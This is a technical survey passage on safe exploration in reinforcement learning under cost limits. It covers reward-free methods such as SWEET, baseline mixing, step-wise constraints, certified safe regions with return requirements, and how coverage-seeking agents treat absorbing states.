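A planner can rule out actions that might exceed the cost limit only if it knows where each action can lead. In an unknown environment, the agent has to learn this by acting, and the limit already applies while it learns. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, studied this problem for reward-free exploration, where the agent gathers data first and receives its task later. They conclude that a limit on expected cost hardly increases the number of runs the agent needs. Their bound on that number grows at the usual rate with the size of the environment and the accuracy required, but it also contains a factor for the strictness of the limit, and that factor can reach the hundreds.

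### Why the agent needs a baseline policy

The agent knows the cost of every state and action but not the transition probabilities. For example, it knows that the hot room is hot but not which doors lead there. Without further information, it cannot tell a safe policy from an unsafe one in its first run, so no algorithm can guarantee staying within the limit from the start. Huang and colleagues therefore give the agent a baseline policy and a margin κ by which the baseline's expected cost is known to stay below the limit. They argue that many engineering systems already have a baseline policy, such as the rules of an existing driving system or the settings that experts use to run a mobile phone network.

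The same assumption is common in work on agents that learn a task. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent that knows a strictly safe policy can, with high probability, avoid violations altogether. If such a policy exists but the agent does not know it, the total violation is bounded but not zero. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) also assumes a strictly safe baseline, because the limit is hardest to meet in the first phase of learning.

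Huang and colleagues scale costs so that no run can cost more than 1. In a 100-step run, each step in the hot room then costs 0.01, and a limit of 5 hot steps becomes 0.05. Suppose the building's operator knows a patrol route that spends an average of one step per run in the hot room. Its margin below the limit is κ = 0.04. The safest possible policy stays in the plain rooms and has the largest margin, Δ = 0.05. The agent does not need to know which policy achieves Δ.

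### How SWEET explores

Huang and colleagues call their method SWEET (for "safe reward-free exploration"). The version for small environments, in which the agent can count its visits to every state, works as follows:

1. The agent follows the baseline policy in its first run.
2. After each run, it updates its estimate of the transition probabilities from its counts of which state followed which action.
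3. It uses the counts to compute an error bound U(π) for any policy π. With high probability, the estimated model's prediction of the expected total of any reward or cost under π is wrong by at most U(π). The bound is high for policies that often take actions the agent has rarely tried.
4. It forms a safe set of policies. While the baseline's estimated cost plus its error bound is at least 0.05 − κ/2, the set contains only the baseline. After that, it contains every policy whose estimated cost plus error bound is at most 0.05.
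5. It runs the policy in the safe set that has the highest error bound, and goes back to step 2.
6. It stops when the highest error bound in the safe set has fallen to a chosen threshold.

The agent then receives a reward function and a cost limit, which may differ from the limit it explored under. It picks the policy with the highest reward in its estimated model among those whose estimated cost plus error bound meets the new limit.

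Step 4 makes exploration safe, because a policy's true expected cost is at most its estimated cost plus the error bound. Step 5 makes exploration efficient, because the agent always runs the safe policy it knows least about.

At first the agent explores very cautiously. For small environments, U(π) is four times the square root of a sum of bonuses. Each bonus shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of visits, and the sum cannot exceed 1. If a policy follows the patrol route but tries an unknown door in a share w of its runs, its error bound is at least 4√w. The patrol route leaves 0.04 of the limit unused, so w can be at most 0.0001, or one run in 10,000. The agent can use the door more often once it has seen enough of what lies behind it.

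### From safe policies to all policies

When SWEET stops, the error bound is below the threshold for every policy in the safe set. The new task may allow policies that the exploration limit forbade, so the agent's model must be accurate for those too. The proof extends the guarantee to them by mixing them with safe ones. A similar argument shows that a positive budget does not keep a coverage-seeking agent out of the hot room.

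The policy with the highest error bound of all may be unsafe, but the agent can mix it with the baseline by choosing at random before each run, following the first policy with probability γ and the baseline otherwise. The mixture's estimated cost is the weighted average of the two estimated costs. Because the error bound is concave, the mixture's error bound is at least γ times the first policy's. If γ is small enough, the mixture belongs to the safe set, where no error bound exceeds the threshold. The first policy's error bound is therefore at most the threshold divided by γ.

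The baseline's margin determines how large γ can be. Huang and colleagues show that the argument always works with γ = κ/4, which limits the unsafe policy's error bound to 4/κ times the threshold, or 100 times for the patrol route. They then repeat the argument with the safest policy in place of the baseline. The agent does not need to know this policy, because only the proof uses it. After enough repetitions, the multiple falls from 4/κ to about 2/Δ, or 40 in the building.

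To predict the result of every policy to within ε, the agent must predict the results of its safe policies to within roughly εΔ/2. Error bounds shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs, so this takes on the order of 1/Δ² times as many runs as predicting those results to within ε.

### The number of runs

Without a cost limit, the best known methods need on the order of T·S²A/ε² runs for an environment with S states, A actions and a horizon of T. This is lower than the S²AT²/ε² given earlier for reward-free exploration because Huang and colleagues scale the total reward of a run to at most 1, though they also allow transition probabilities that may differ from step to step, which adds a factor of T. On this scale, the original algorithm of Jin and colleagues needs T³S²A/ε² runs, and later work by Kaufmann and colleagues and by Ménard and colleagues removed two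 of the three factors of T.

Huang and colleagues give SWEET's bound for three cases. The last column shows the factor by which the limit multiplies the number of runs in the building when ε is small. Δ_min is the smallest margin that any limit may have, during exploration or afterwards, and is also 0.05 in the building.

| Limit | Runs needed, up to constants and logarithms | Factor in the building |
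|---|---|---|
| None | T·S²A/ε² | 1 |
| During exploration only | (T·S²A/Δ²) · (1/ε² + 1/κ²) | 400 |
| During exploration and for the later task | (T·S²A/Δ²) · (1/(ε²Δ_min²) + 1/κ²) | 160,000 |

All three rows depend on states, actions, horizon and ε in the same way, which is the basis for "nearly no additional" in the title. Huang and colleagues treat the rest as constant factors. But a margin Δ of 0.1 multiplies the number of runs by at least 100. Costs are never negative, so Δ cannot exceed the limit, and a limit of 1% of the maximum cost multiplies the number of runs by at least 10,000. At a limit of zero, Δ is also zero and the bound is infinite, so the theorem does not cover a hazard that the agent must never enter.

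The baseline's margin κ matters less. It appears only in a term that does not depend on ε, so a poor baseline delays the start of exploration but does not slow it down later.

Huang and colleagues also extend SWEET to environments that are too large for counting. In a low-rank MDP, each transition probability is the product of two lists of d numbers, one describing the current state and action and the other the next state. The agent must learn these lists. The bound depends on d instead of the number of states. Without a cost limit, it is T³d⁴A²/ε², which was better than any earlier result for such environments.

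Staying safe takes more data here. The agent has to choose some actions at random to learn the lists, but to stay within the limit it may do so only with probability κ/6 at two steps of each run. This multiplies the main term of the bound by a further 1/κ². With a limit during exploration only, the total factor in the building is 1/(κ²Δ²), or 250,000. The theorem also assumes that the agent starts with a finite list of candidate models that includes the true one, and that it can find the best fit among them.

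### How much of the extra data is necessary

SWEET's bound is an upper bound, so the true number of runs may be lower. A simpler method gives a better bound when the limit applies only during exploration. It comes from work on agents that have a reward. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse an algorithm, S-OPS, that tosses a coin before each run to choose between a new policy and the baseline. If w is a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's cost, the probability of choosing the baseline is

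λ = (w − limit) / (w − cost of the baseline)

The expected cost of the mixture is then at most the limit. An agent that knows nothing about the new policy can set w to its maximum, 1. With the patrol route as the baseline, λ = 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96, so the agent can run any policy in 4% of its runs.

The calculation does not use the reward, so it also works for reward-free exploration. An agent could run an existing unconstrained algorithm in those 4% of runs and follow the patrol route in the others. It would need about 25 times as many runs as an unconstrained agent to collect the same exploration data, compared with 400 times in SWEET's bound. In general, the factor is about 1/κ instead of 1/Δ². SWEET may still do better in practice, because it explores in every run, while the coin-toss method follows the patrol route in 96% of them. SWEET's worst-case bound does not reflect this advantage.

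Some extra data is unavoidable. Suppose everything the agent has yet to learn lies behind one door, and any run through the door costs the maximum of 1. Under a limit of 0.05, the agent can go through in at most one run out of 20, so it needs at least 20 times as many runs as an unconstrained agent to see the same amount. The necessary factor here is 1/Δ, close to what the coin toss achieves.

If the final policy may not exceed the cost limit at all, learning it takes more samples by an unavoidable factor of 1/Δ², where Δ is the scaled margin. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) proves this for an agent that knows its reward and can sample any state and action from a simulator. If the policy may exceed the limit by ε, the constraint does not increase the number of samples, up to logarithmic factors.

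An agent that can estimate costs only to within e has to stay about e below the limit. It can do this by mixing in the safest policy with a weight of e/Δ, which may lose up to e/Δ of the reward. To lose at most ε, it must estimate the cost to within εΔ. With ε = 0.1 and a margin Δ of 0.05, this is 0.005, or half a hot step per run.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) shows that having a simulator makes little difference to the amount of data needed. An agent that has to start each run from the beginning needs on the order of SAT³/ε² runs if its final policy may exceed the limit by ε, and SAT⁵/(ε²ζ²) if it may not exceed the limit at all, where ζ is the margin in unscaled units. In the building, ζ is 5 hot steps, so the second figure is 400 times the first. In both papers, the strict limit applies to the final policy, not to the runs that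 produce the data.

There appears to be no published lower bound for safe reward-free exploration. The closest is in *SaVeR* (2024), which studies collecting data under a safety limit to estimate a given policy's performance. There too, the error shrinks at the same rate as without a limit, but the lower bound includes a factor that depends on the baseline's cost and the limit. It remains open whether the factors for exploration and the later task in the third row of the table have to multiply.

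An agent can also improve on a poor baseline before its main exploration. If the operator's patrol route takes 4 of the 5 permitted hot steps per run, its margin is 0.01, and the coin toss lets the agent try unknown policies in only about 1% of its runs. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with a larger margin, while keeping the expected cost of every run within the limit. It finds one with at least half the largest possible margin within about 1/(κΔ) runs (2,000 here), multiplied by factors for the size of the environment. From then on, the larger margin determines how fast the agent learns. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no safe algorithm can avoid this one-off delay.

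### What the agent does in the dangerous region

Huang and colleagues describe the limit as applying to the cumulative cost of each run, but their formal definition limits the expected cost of the policy the agent follows in that run. This is stricter than a limit on the average over all of training, because the agent cannot offset a high-cost policy in one run with a low-cost policy in another. It still allows policy B, which spends one run in 20 entirely in the hot room, because it constrains only the expected cost. The coin toss goes further and leaves 4% of runs with no limit.

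The final guarantee also covers every policy, including unsafe ones. To predict what would happen under a policy that stays in the hot room, the agent must visit the hot room enough times itself. The limit spreads these visits over more runs but does not reduce their total. With the coin toss, the exploring runs are the same as an unconstrained agent's, so they cause the same total damage, and the patrol route adds its own hot steps. SWEET's bound permits even more hot steps. If SWEET needed 400 times as many runs as an unconstrained agent and used its full budget in each, it would take 20 times as many hot steps as an unconstrained agent that never left the hot room.

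Whether this matters depends on the kind of harm. If the heat drains a battery that the operator recharges after every run, a limit on the cost per run is enough. If the damage accumulates across runs, or if a single visit is fatal, the total cost over all runs matters, and SWEET offers no more protection than an unconstrained explorer.

An agent that will always work under the same cost limit can learn less, because it doesn't need to know what happens under policies it will never use. *ActSafe* (2024) also chooses policies by how uncertain the model is about them, but it bounds the remaining uncertainty only for the policies in its safe set.

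Miryoosefi and Jin (2021), in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead explore without any limit. Their method runs the exploration phase of an existing reward-free algorithm unchanged and introduces the constraints only afterwards, in the planning phase. The constraints may be any convex condition on the expected totals of several quantities, such as energy use and number of collisions. Planning is a repeated game in which one player chooses how much weight to put on each quantity, and the other uses the exploration data to compute the best policy for those weights. The method returns an even mixture of the policies from all rounds, which meets the constraints to within ε.

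With d quantities, the method needs on the order of min(d, S) · T⁴SA/ε² runs. If d is small, this grows only linearly with the number of states, because the agent has to plan for combinations of d known quantities, not for every conceivable reward. Miryoosefi and Jin also give a rate of d_lin³T⁶/ε² for linear MDPs, where d_lin is the number of features that describe a state and action. Neither rate is directly comparable with SWEET's because the rewards are on a different scale. Exploring first and adding constraints later is reasonable in a simulator, but a robot in a real building would do its damage while exploring, before the constraints apply.

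### Safe exploration with an entropy objective

To work out how many runs an agent without a cost limit needs to find a maximum-entropy policy, Tiapkin and colleagues turn the problem into a prediction game. A forecaster uses counts from earlier runs to predict which state-action pairs the agent will visit. For each visit, the agent receives a reward of ln(1/p), where p is the share of visits the forecaster predicted for that pair, so the reward is largest for the pairs the forecaster least expected.

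EntGame uses one run per round and needs about T⁴S²A/ε² runs to bring the entropy, summed over the steps of a run, within ε of the maximum. The method of Hazan and colleagues needs on the order of T⁴S²A/ε³ + S³/ε⁶ runs for the same accuracy. A version that adds some policy entropy needs only T²SA/ε² runs when ε is small.

No published method appears to maximise state entropy in an unknown environment while keeping the expected cost of every run within a limit. CEM and the penalty method of Wolf and colleagues may exceed the limit during training. But the parts for such a method exist. The agent's reward in the prediction game changes from run to run, and Zuo and Stradi allow the reward to change arbitrarily. The forecaster's predictions never reach zero, so the reward has a maximum and the designer can rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, as Zuo and Stradi's theory requires. An agent that played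 the game with MA-OPS would stay within the limit from its first run, in expectation. Its average visits would approach the most even spread that the limit allows, which still includes time in the hot room.

### Limits at every step, without a baseline

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) limits the cost at every step instead of the total cost, for hazards that the agent should learn to avoid altogether. A state is unsafe if its cost exceeds the limit. The violation is the sum of the excesses over all steps, so low costs elsewhere cannot offset it. The agent has no baseline policy and does not know the costs in advance, but it receives a noisy cost signal in each state it visits.

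Their reward-free algorithm, SRF-UCRL, first assumes that every state is safe and no action is dangerous. After each run it records which states have followed which actions, and marks a state as unsafe once its cost signals are clearly above the limit. It then works backwards, also marking any state in which every action might lead to an unsafe state, as in the calculation of Castellano and colleagues with a budget of zero. Among the actions that still look safe, the agent takes those it is most uncertain about. It may use the room with the slippery floor for a while, since slides are rare, but it stays out once it has slid enough to learn that every action there carries a risk.

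This agent breaks the limit at first, which Xiong and colleagues point out it cannot avoid. They prove that its total violation grows at most with the square root of S times the number of steps taken, plus a fixed amount of order S²AT². The violation per run therefore falls towards zero, whereas SWEET's agent may use its full budget for as long as it explores. The fixed part of this bound is large, 1.25 million in the building, because the proof allows for every newly discovered transition to spoil an entire run. For the version of the problem with a reward, they also show that some square-root growth in violation is unavoidable for any algorithm that learns the task well.

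The cost limit requires little extra data in this case. An unconstrained algorithm of the same type needs on the order of (T⁴SA/ε²) · S runs, and the limit adds (S²AT²/ε) · S, which is always the smaller term in the building. Neither term includes a factor for the safety margin, because the final policy may still exceed the limit by ε in expectation and the agent has to model only the policies that avoid the unsafe states.

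An agent that must stay within a cost limit at every step from the start needs prior knowledge. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) studies agents that already know a safe action while they learn a task. It proves that their total shortfall in reward grows at least as fast as the inverse square of a gap, essentially the distance between the limit and the safe action's cost.

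Experiments have barely tested this theory. Huang and colleagues report none in the main text of their paper. Xiong and colleagues compared SRF-UCRL with an unconstrained reward-free algorithm. SRF-UCRL's policies approached the highest reward achievable without entering unsafe states, and their expected violation fell to zero, while the other algorithm's policies continued to enter unsafe states. But the plots for this comparison show only the policies that exploration produced, not how often the agent entered unsafe states while exploring.

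## Exploring only where safety and return can be certified

A limit on average cost restricts how often an agent visits hazards. Another approach lets the agent go somewhere only when it has evidence that it will be safe there or can get back. The agent starts with a few states or policies that the designer knows to be safe, much as SWEET starts from a baseline policy. It uses what it learns from these to certify others, which expands the region it may explore.

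### A way home with a set probability

Exploration theory usually assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before they had explored much, and they turn the assumption into a requirement. Their agent explores from a home state until an operator recalls it, which may happen at any step. It does not know its environment but has a belief, which is a probability for each environment it might be in. An exploring policy is safe at level p if some return policy satisfies

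P(the return policy gets the agent home from wherever the recall finds it) ≥ p

The probability covers chance events, the time of the recall and the agent's uncertainty about the environment.

The definition applies to whole policies because a list of safe states is not enough. Suppose each step on the building's slippery floor carries a 1% chance of sliding into the pit. An agent that takes one step there can still get home with probability 0.99, but after 25 steps the probability is only 0.78. The return policy must also be the same for every environment the agent might be in. If one of two doors leads home and the other into the pit, a way back always exists, but an agent that cannot tell the doors apart has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

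The recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step, so the chance that the agent is in a given state when recalled equals that state's discounted visit share. In a building that the agent knows, a level of p = 0.98 therefore limits the pit's share to 2%. This is an expected-cost constraint with a positive budget, and a coverage-seeking agent would use the whole budget. Its entropy would rise from 1.386 to about 1.457, and it would be in the pit at one recall in 50.

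Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard if the agent is uncertain about its environment. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning a 3SAT formula into an environment. To get home, the agent must go through one passage for each clause of the formula, and a passage opens only if at least one of the clause's three terms is true. The agent does not know which variables are true, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

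They therefore use a stricter requirement that is easier to check. It starts by averaging the transition probabilities over the belief, but the average alone is misleading. Suppose the agent must come back through a door that it has never tried from the far side, and believes that the door opens with probability 0.8. A door that does not open stays shut, so the agent gets home with probability 0.8. In the averaged environment, each attempt works with probability 0.8 and the agent can keep trying, so it always gets home. A penalty on uncertain actions corrects this:

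σ(s, a) = Σ E[min(0, P(s' | s, a) − P_mean(s' | s, a))], with the sum running over all next states s'

For the door, σ is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32 per attempt. The agent needs 1.25 attempts on average, so its estimated probability of getting home is 1 − 1.25 × 0.32 = 0.6. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that this estimate never exceeds the true probability. Here the estimated risk of getting stuck is 40%, twice the true risk of 20%, and Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in their grid worlds.

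The agent then plans in two steps. It first solves an ordinary MDP to find the best return policy for every state. It then solves a constrained MDP to find the exploring policy with the highest exploration bonus among those that meet the return requirement. It repeats both steps after each move, because every observation changes its belief.

In the grid worlds, each square had a height from 1 to 5. The agent could drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of neighbouring squares. Ordinary explorers soon dropped into places they could not climb out of. The safe explorer put off a risky move until it had seen enough of the map to know a way back. In randomly generated worlds, the safe explorer also uncovered more of the map than the ordinary explorers, because it did not get stuck.

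Moldovan and Abbeel then simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. They measured how much each explorer reduced the entropy of its terrain model, meaning its uncertainty about ground height.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in the entropy of the terrain model | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
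| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The rover without a return requirement learned least because it quickly got stuck in a crater. A requirement based only on the averaged environment did just as badly, even at a level of 0.98. At a level of 1, the rover could not explore at all. These results come from a single stretch of terrain, but they show that a return requirement can improve coverage as well as safety where traps are common.

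### Safe, reachable and returnable

SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), assumes that the agent knows where each action leads but not the value of some safety measure in each state, which must stay on the right side of a threshold. The agent learns this measure with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values in unvisited states and gives an uncertainty for each prediction.

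The algorithm adds a state to the certified set only if it passes three tests:

1. The state is safe. The measurements, together with a bound on how fast the safety measure can change, put it on the right side of the threshold.
2. The state is reachable in one step from the certified set.
3. The state is returnable. A path leads from it back to the certified set through states that also pass the first test.

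Suppose the agent tolerates temperatures up to 60 degrees, and the temperature changes by at most 2 degrees per metre. If the agent is confident that a spot is no hotter than 50 degrees, everywhere within 5 metres passes the first test. The agent then considers the certified states where a good reading could extend the safe region. It takes the shortest safe path to the one it is least certain about and measures the temperature there.

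Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state. After a finite number of measurements, it has also certified every state that any algorithm could certify from the same start at the chosen accuracy.

The test map covered 120 by 70 metres of Mars and included a hill too steep for the rover to climb and a crater it could not climb out of. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater. Without the return test, the rover quickly got stuck. With the return test but no safety threshold, it crossed the crater's edge and tried an unsafe move.

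The theorem's guarantee did not cover the rover in this test. For a failure probability of 5%, the theorem requires a confidence interval that extends hundreds of standard deviations either side of the prediction after 100 measurements. Turchetta and colleagues used about 1.4 standard deviations, and they also had to tune the model to make exploration both safe and useful. The result is therefore evidence that the three tests work together, but not that the guarantee is practical.

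### Certifying policies instead of states

SafeMDP requires a finite, deterministic environment. For robots with continuous states, three recent methods certify whole policies. Each learns a model of the dynamics, estimates the model's uncertainty, and limits the expected cost of a run. None requires the agent to be able to return, because every run ends with a reset. These methods would account for the pit only if the designer assigned it a cost.

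*ActSafe* considers every dynamics model consistent with the data so far. A policy counts as safe if its expected cost stays within the limit under the worst of these models. The agent runs the safe policy that should take it through the states where the model is least certain. The new data reduce this uncertainty, so the worst-case cost falls and more policies qualify as safe. After a set number of runs, the agent stops exploring and maximises its task reward. With high probability, every policy it runs meets the limit, provided the designer supplies at least one safe policy and the dynamics are smooth enough for the model to capture.

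The agent incurred no safety cost in ten exploratory runs on each of two simulated systems, a pendulum and a cart with a pole. A version that relied on the model's average prediction was unsafe, as was an agent that explored without a limit. In the pendulum test, the agent covered the permitted states well, though it later earned less reward than the less cautious agents.

The guarantee had to be relaxed in tests with camera images, because an untrained neural network gives no useful estimate of its uncertainty. The agent first collected 200,000 steps of data with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. This was less than 5% of the total, and violations afterwards were much rarer than with other methods. But a robot that needs such a warm-up in the real world would do its damage during that period.

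*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids the usually intractable search for the worst model. The method draws models at random from the agent's initial belief and requires the policy to meet a slightly stricter limit under all of them. The guarantee holds if at least one draw is close to the true model. The number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. If a draw has a 10% chance of being close in each dimension, 95% confidence takes about 300 draws in two dimensions and 30,000 in four. In the paper's experiments, far fewer were enough.

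This method also treats exploration as a constraint. The agent maximises its task reward, but its policy must encounter at least a set amount of model uncertainty. If the best policy for the task already does so, the constraint has no effect. Once no safe policy can meet the constraint, the model is accurate enough for all safe policies and exploration ends.

Vignola and colleagues tested the method on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a tyre obstacle. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. They first trained the agent's model on recorded drives, then let the agent learn on the car at 60 control steps per second. Over three training runs with different random seeds, the agent improved on its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit. A version that used only the average cost estimate incurred higher costs.

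Wendl and colleagues used a similar car with three obstacles. Their agent hands control to a known safe policy when it might exceed its cost budget. They train the learning policy in simulated runs that end at handover, with a final reward equal to the least the safe policy could be expected to earn from there. The agent therefore looks for ways to earn more than the safe policy without triggering a handover, and a bonus for model uncertainty widens the range of policies it can use. Over five seeds, the car earned roughly twice the reward of its starting policy, which came from a simulator, and stayed within its cost budget throughout.

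These are the strongest results on real hardware, but both tests limit average cost, and both papers leave learning without resets to future work. The proof by Wendl and colleagues also assumes that, from every state, the safe policy's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best policy within the limit, which is a strong assumption for a policy trained in an imperfect simulator.

### How far the certified region can grow

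Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, work out where this kind of growth stops. Their model gives each state and action a set of possible next states that includes the true one. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs that obeys the safety constraint and that the agent cannot leave, whichever possible next state is the true one. Data from the zone shrink the sets, which makes the model more precise. A more precise model allows a larger zone, which provides more data. The process ends when neither the zone nor the model can improve.

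The agent collects data only inside the zone, so the zone can grow only if those data rule out some transitions outside it. Yang and colleagues prove that this requires some form of continuity. They use a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the next state can change with the current state and action. Suppose a push moves the agent from position 3 to position 5. With L = 2, the same push from position 4 must take it between 3 and 7, so it cannot go over a cliff at 8. With L = 4, it could land between 1 and 9, so the agent has to stay away.

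A designer rarely knows L exactly. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of overestimating it in a simple simulation of a moving point whose speed the agent controls. The true L was 1.73. The table gives the share of the largest feasible zone that the agent certified. By default, the agent started with exact knowledge of the dynamics in a small region of radius 2.

| Setting | Share of the largest zone certified |
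|---|---|
| L = 1.73 (the true value) | 100% |
| L = 1.90 | 100% |
| L = 2.00 | 1.08% |
| L = 2.50 | 0.84% |
| True L, exactly known region of radius 1 | 0.44% |
| True L, no exactly known region | 0.04% |

A 10% overestimate of L left the certified share at 100%, but a 16% overestimate reduced it to about 1%. The size of the starting region had a similar all-or-nothing effect. On a simulated pendulum, the agent certified only 52% of the largest zone, even with the default settings. Part of the shortfall may arise because the algorithm approximates an NP-hard step. On a simulated unicycle, the share was 96%, with no region known exactly.

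Underestimating L is worse, because the agent may then rule out transitions that can really happen and certify an unsafe zone. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the zone reaches a reasonable size, without going below the true value. But the zone also grows when the estimate is too low, so a reasonable size doesn't show that the estimate is right. Data can help estimate L, but the agent can safely collect it only inside its current zone, and the dynamics may change faster outside it. Even with an imperfect model, the agent stays safe as long as the model's worst case is at least as bad as what really happens.

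The building has no smoothness to rely on, so the agent can't use its measurements in the four plain rooms to predict whether an untried door leads to another plain room or the pit. A method that requires certification would keep it in those rooms forever. To explore further, the agent would need a warning sign that varies gradually, such as rising heat or sloping ground.

### Certified exploration and state entropy

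None of these agents maximises state entropy. Most seek model uncertainty or information about the environment, and these objectives fade as the agent learns. Once it knows the hot room well, it learns almost nothing from another visit, so it has no reason to return. A state-entropy agent without a limit keeps spending 20 of every 100 steps there, however well it knows the room.

An agent can also get information from places it never visits. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover reduced the entropy of its terrain model by measuring heights at a distance, whereas state entropy depends only on where the agent has been. A high score on one measure therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on the other, although both objectives draw the agent towards unvisited places.

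The certificates do not depend on the objective. Moldovan and Abbeel designed their return requirement to work with any exploration bonus. They plan over visit distributions, in which the requirement is linear, so the problem would still be convex if state entropy replaced the bonus. In SafeMDP's certified set, a safe path connects any two states. This is close to the ergodicity that entropy theory usually assumes, but here the agent has established it.

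An entropy agent that may visit only certified states never enters the hot room. Methods that certify policies allow any policy whose expected cost is within the limit, so under them an entropy agent would still visit the hot room as often as the limit allows.

Maximizing state entropy is also less effective than SafeMDP at expanding the certified region. If only one of 100 certified states borders uncertified states, an agent that visits all 100 evenly spends 1% of its time there, while SafeMDP goes directly to it. Turchetta and colleagues tested a version of their rover that measured the most uncertain safe moves, whether or not they could expand the region. It remained safe but explored only a small part of the area that the full algorithm covered with the same number of measurements.

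Certification also rules out some harmless places. An agent limited to certified states never reaches plain rooms beyond the hot room, however much coverage a single hot step would add. SafeMDP also rejects four harmless rooms behind a one-way door, because the agent could not return from them. The guarantee of Vignola and colleagues covers only policies connected to the agent's starting policies by a continuous path of safe ones, and a larger safety margin can break that path. Yang and colleagues point out that the agent can explore a separate safe region only by starting again inside it, so the designer must know a safe place there.

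## Whether coverage-seeking agents avoid states they cannot leave

An agent that seeks coverage can still need a certificate of return. Its objective gives it a reason to stay out of absorbing states, because entering one ends its exploration. But in the building with the pit, that reason only makes the agent wait before it goes in.

### Entering at the end of a run

Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and the agent can step into the pit from any of the four plain rooms. If it goes in on its first move, its visits have almost no entropy. If it never goes in, it can reach 1.386. If it enters halfway, it can also reach 1.386, because the gain from a fifth state cancels out the time lost in the plain rooms. Entering any later gives a higher entropy than staying out. The best plan is to spend 20 steps in each plain room and then enter at step 80. All five states then have equal shares, and the entropy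 is 1.609, as high as with the hot room.

The agent gives up little by entering the pit because the end of the run would stop its exploration anyway. Entering for only the last step raises the entropy from 1.386 to 1.428. A longer run only delays the entry. In a run of 1,000 steps, the agent enters at step 800.

Measuring coverage within a single run does not help, since this plan has the highest possible entropy in every run. Risk aversion about coverage does not help either, because coverage does not vary between runs. The cautious robot of Santos and colleagues avoided places where it might accidentally get stuck, possibly early in the run. An agent that chooses when to enter such a place does not face that risk.

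The pooled objective also allows the agent to enter the pit much earlier. An agent that goes straight into the pit in one run out of five, and covers the plain rooms in the others, has practically the same pooled entropy of 1.609. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a more extreme example with three states, where every policy that maximises the discounted objective of Hazan and colleagues picks a state at random and stays in it. The paper uses the example to show that the agent misses information, since a different first action would have revealed an unknown feature of the environment. The example also shows that getting stuck does not lower the pooled objective as long as different runs get stuck in different places.

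With a discount factor of 0.99 and no final step, the best fixed policy, whose action probabilities never change, enters the pit with a probability of about 0.0025 at each step. This gives the pit a discounted share of 20%, so if an operator recalls the agent with a probability of 1% at each step, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's model, the agent is in the pit at one recall in five. It is in the pit after 100 steps in 22% of runs and after 1,000 steps in 92%. The agent almost surely enters the pit eventually, and a discount factor closer to 1 only delays this.

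Long-run averages change the result. If the agent keeps moving among all four rooms under a fixed policy, any positive chance of entering the pit brings its long-run share of time there to 100% and its entropy to zero, so it does better to stay out. But an agent with memory can choose at random once, at the start, whether to enter. If it enters in one run out of five, the pooled entropy is again 1.609. The agent is sure to stay out only if the objective is the long-run entropy of each run, because any run that enters the pit then scores zero.

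### Charging for steps or for entries

A designer who wants to protect the agent therefore has to assign a cost to the pit. The cost could be 1 for every step in the pit, as in the hot room, or 1 for entering and 0 afterwards. The table compares these two options in a 100-step run without discounting.

| Limit on the average run | An optimal plan under the pooled objective | Most runs that can end in the pit | Pooled entropy |
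|---|---|---|---|
| None | Enter at step 80 of every run | All | 1.609 |
| 5 steps in the pit | Enter at step 95 of every run | All | 1.515 |
| 0.05 entries | Enter at the start of one run in 20 | 5% | 1.515 |
| 0.05 steps in the pit | Enter for the last step of one run in 20 | 5% | 1.390 |
| No entries | Never enter | None | 1.386 |

The second and third limits allow the same pooled visit distribution, with 5% of all steps in the pit. But the operator may lose the agent in every run under the charge per step, and in at most one run out of 20 under the charge per entry. A charge per step also limits the number of losses once the budget is below one step, because each entry puts the agent in the pit for at least one step.

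The charge per step works worse with the single-run objective. In the hot room, that objective excluded the policy of spending one whole run in 20 there, but in the pit this policy loses the fewest agents. The single-run optimum is instead to enter the pit at step 95 of every run, because the first few steps there add the most entropy. Under the charge per entry, the single-run agent enters at step 80 of one run in 20, and its remaining steps in the pit add no further charge.

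Discounting makes the two charges equal. If the agent enters the pit at step t, the discounted share of time it spends there is γ^t, and so is the discounted charge for a single entry. With γ = 0.99, an agent that enters at step 299 of every run still meets a budget of 0.05 under either charge. Limiting how many agents are lost therefore requires an undiscounted charge for entry.

### Adding up future entropy

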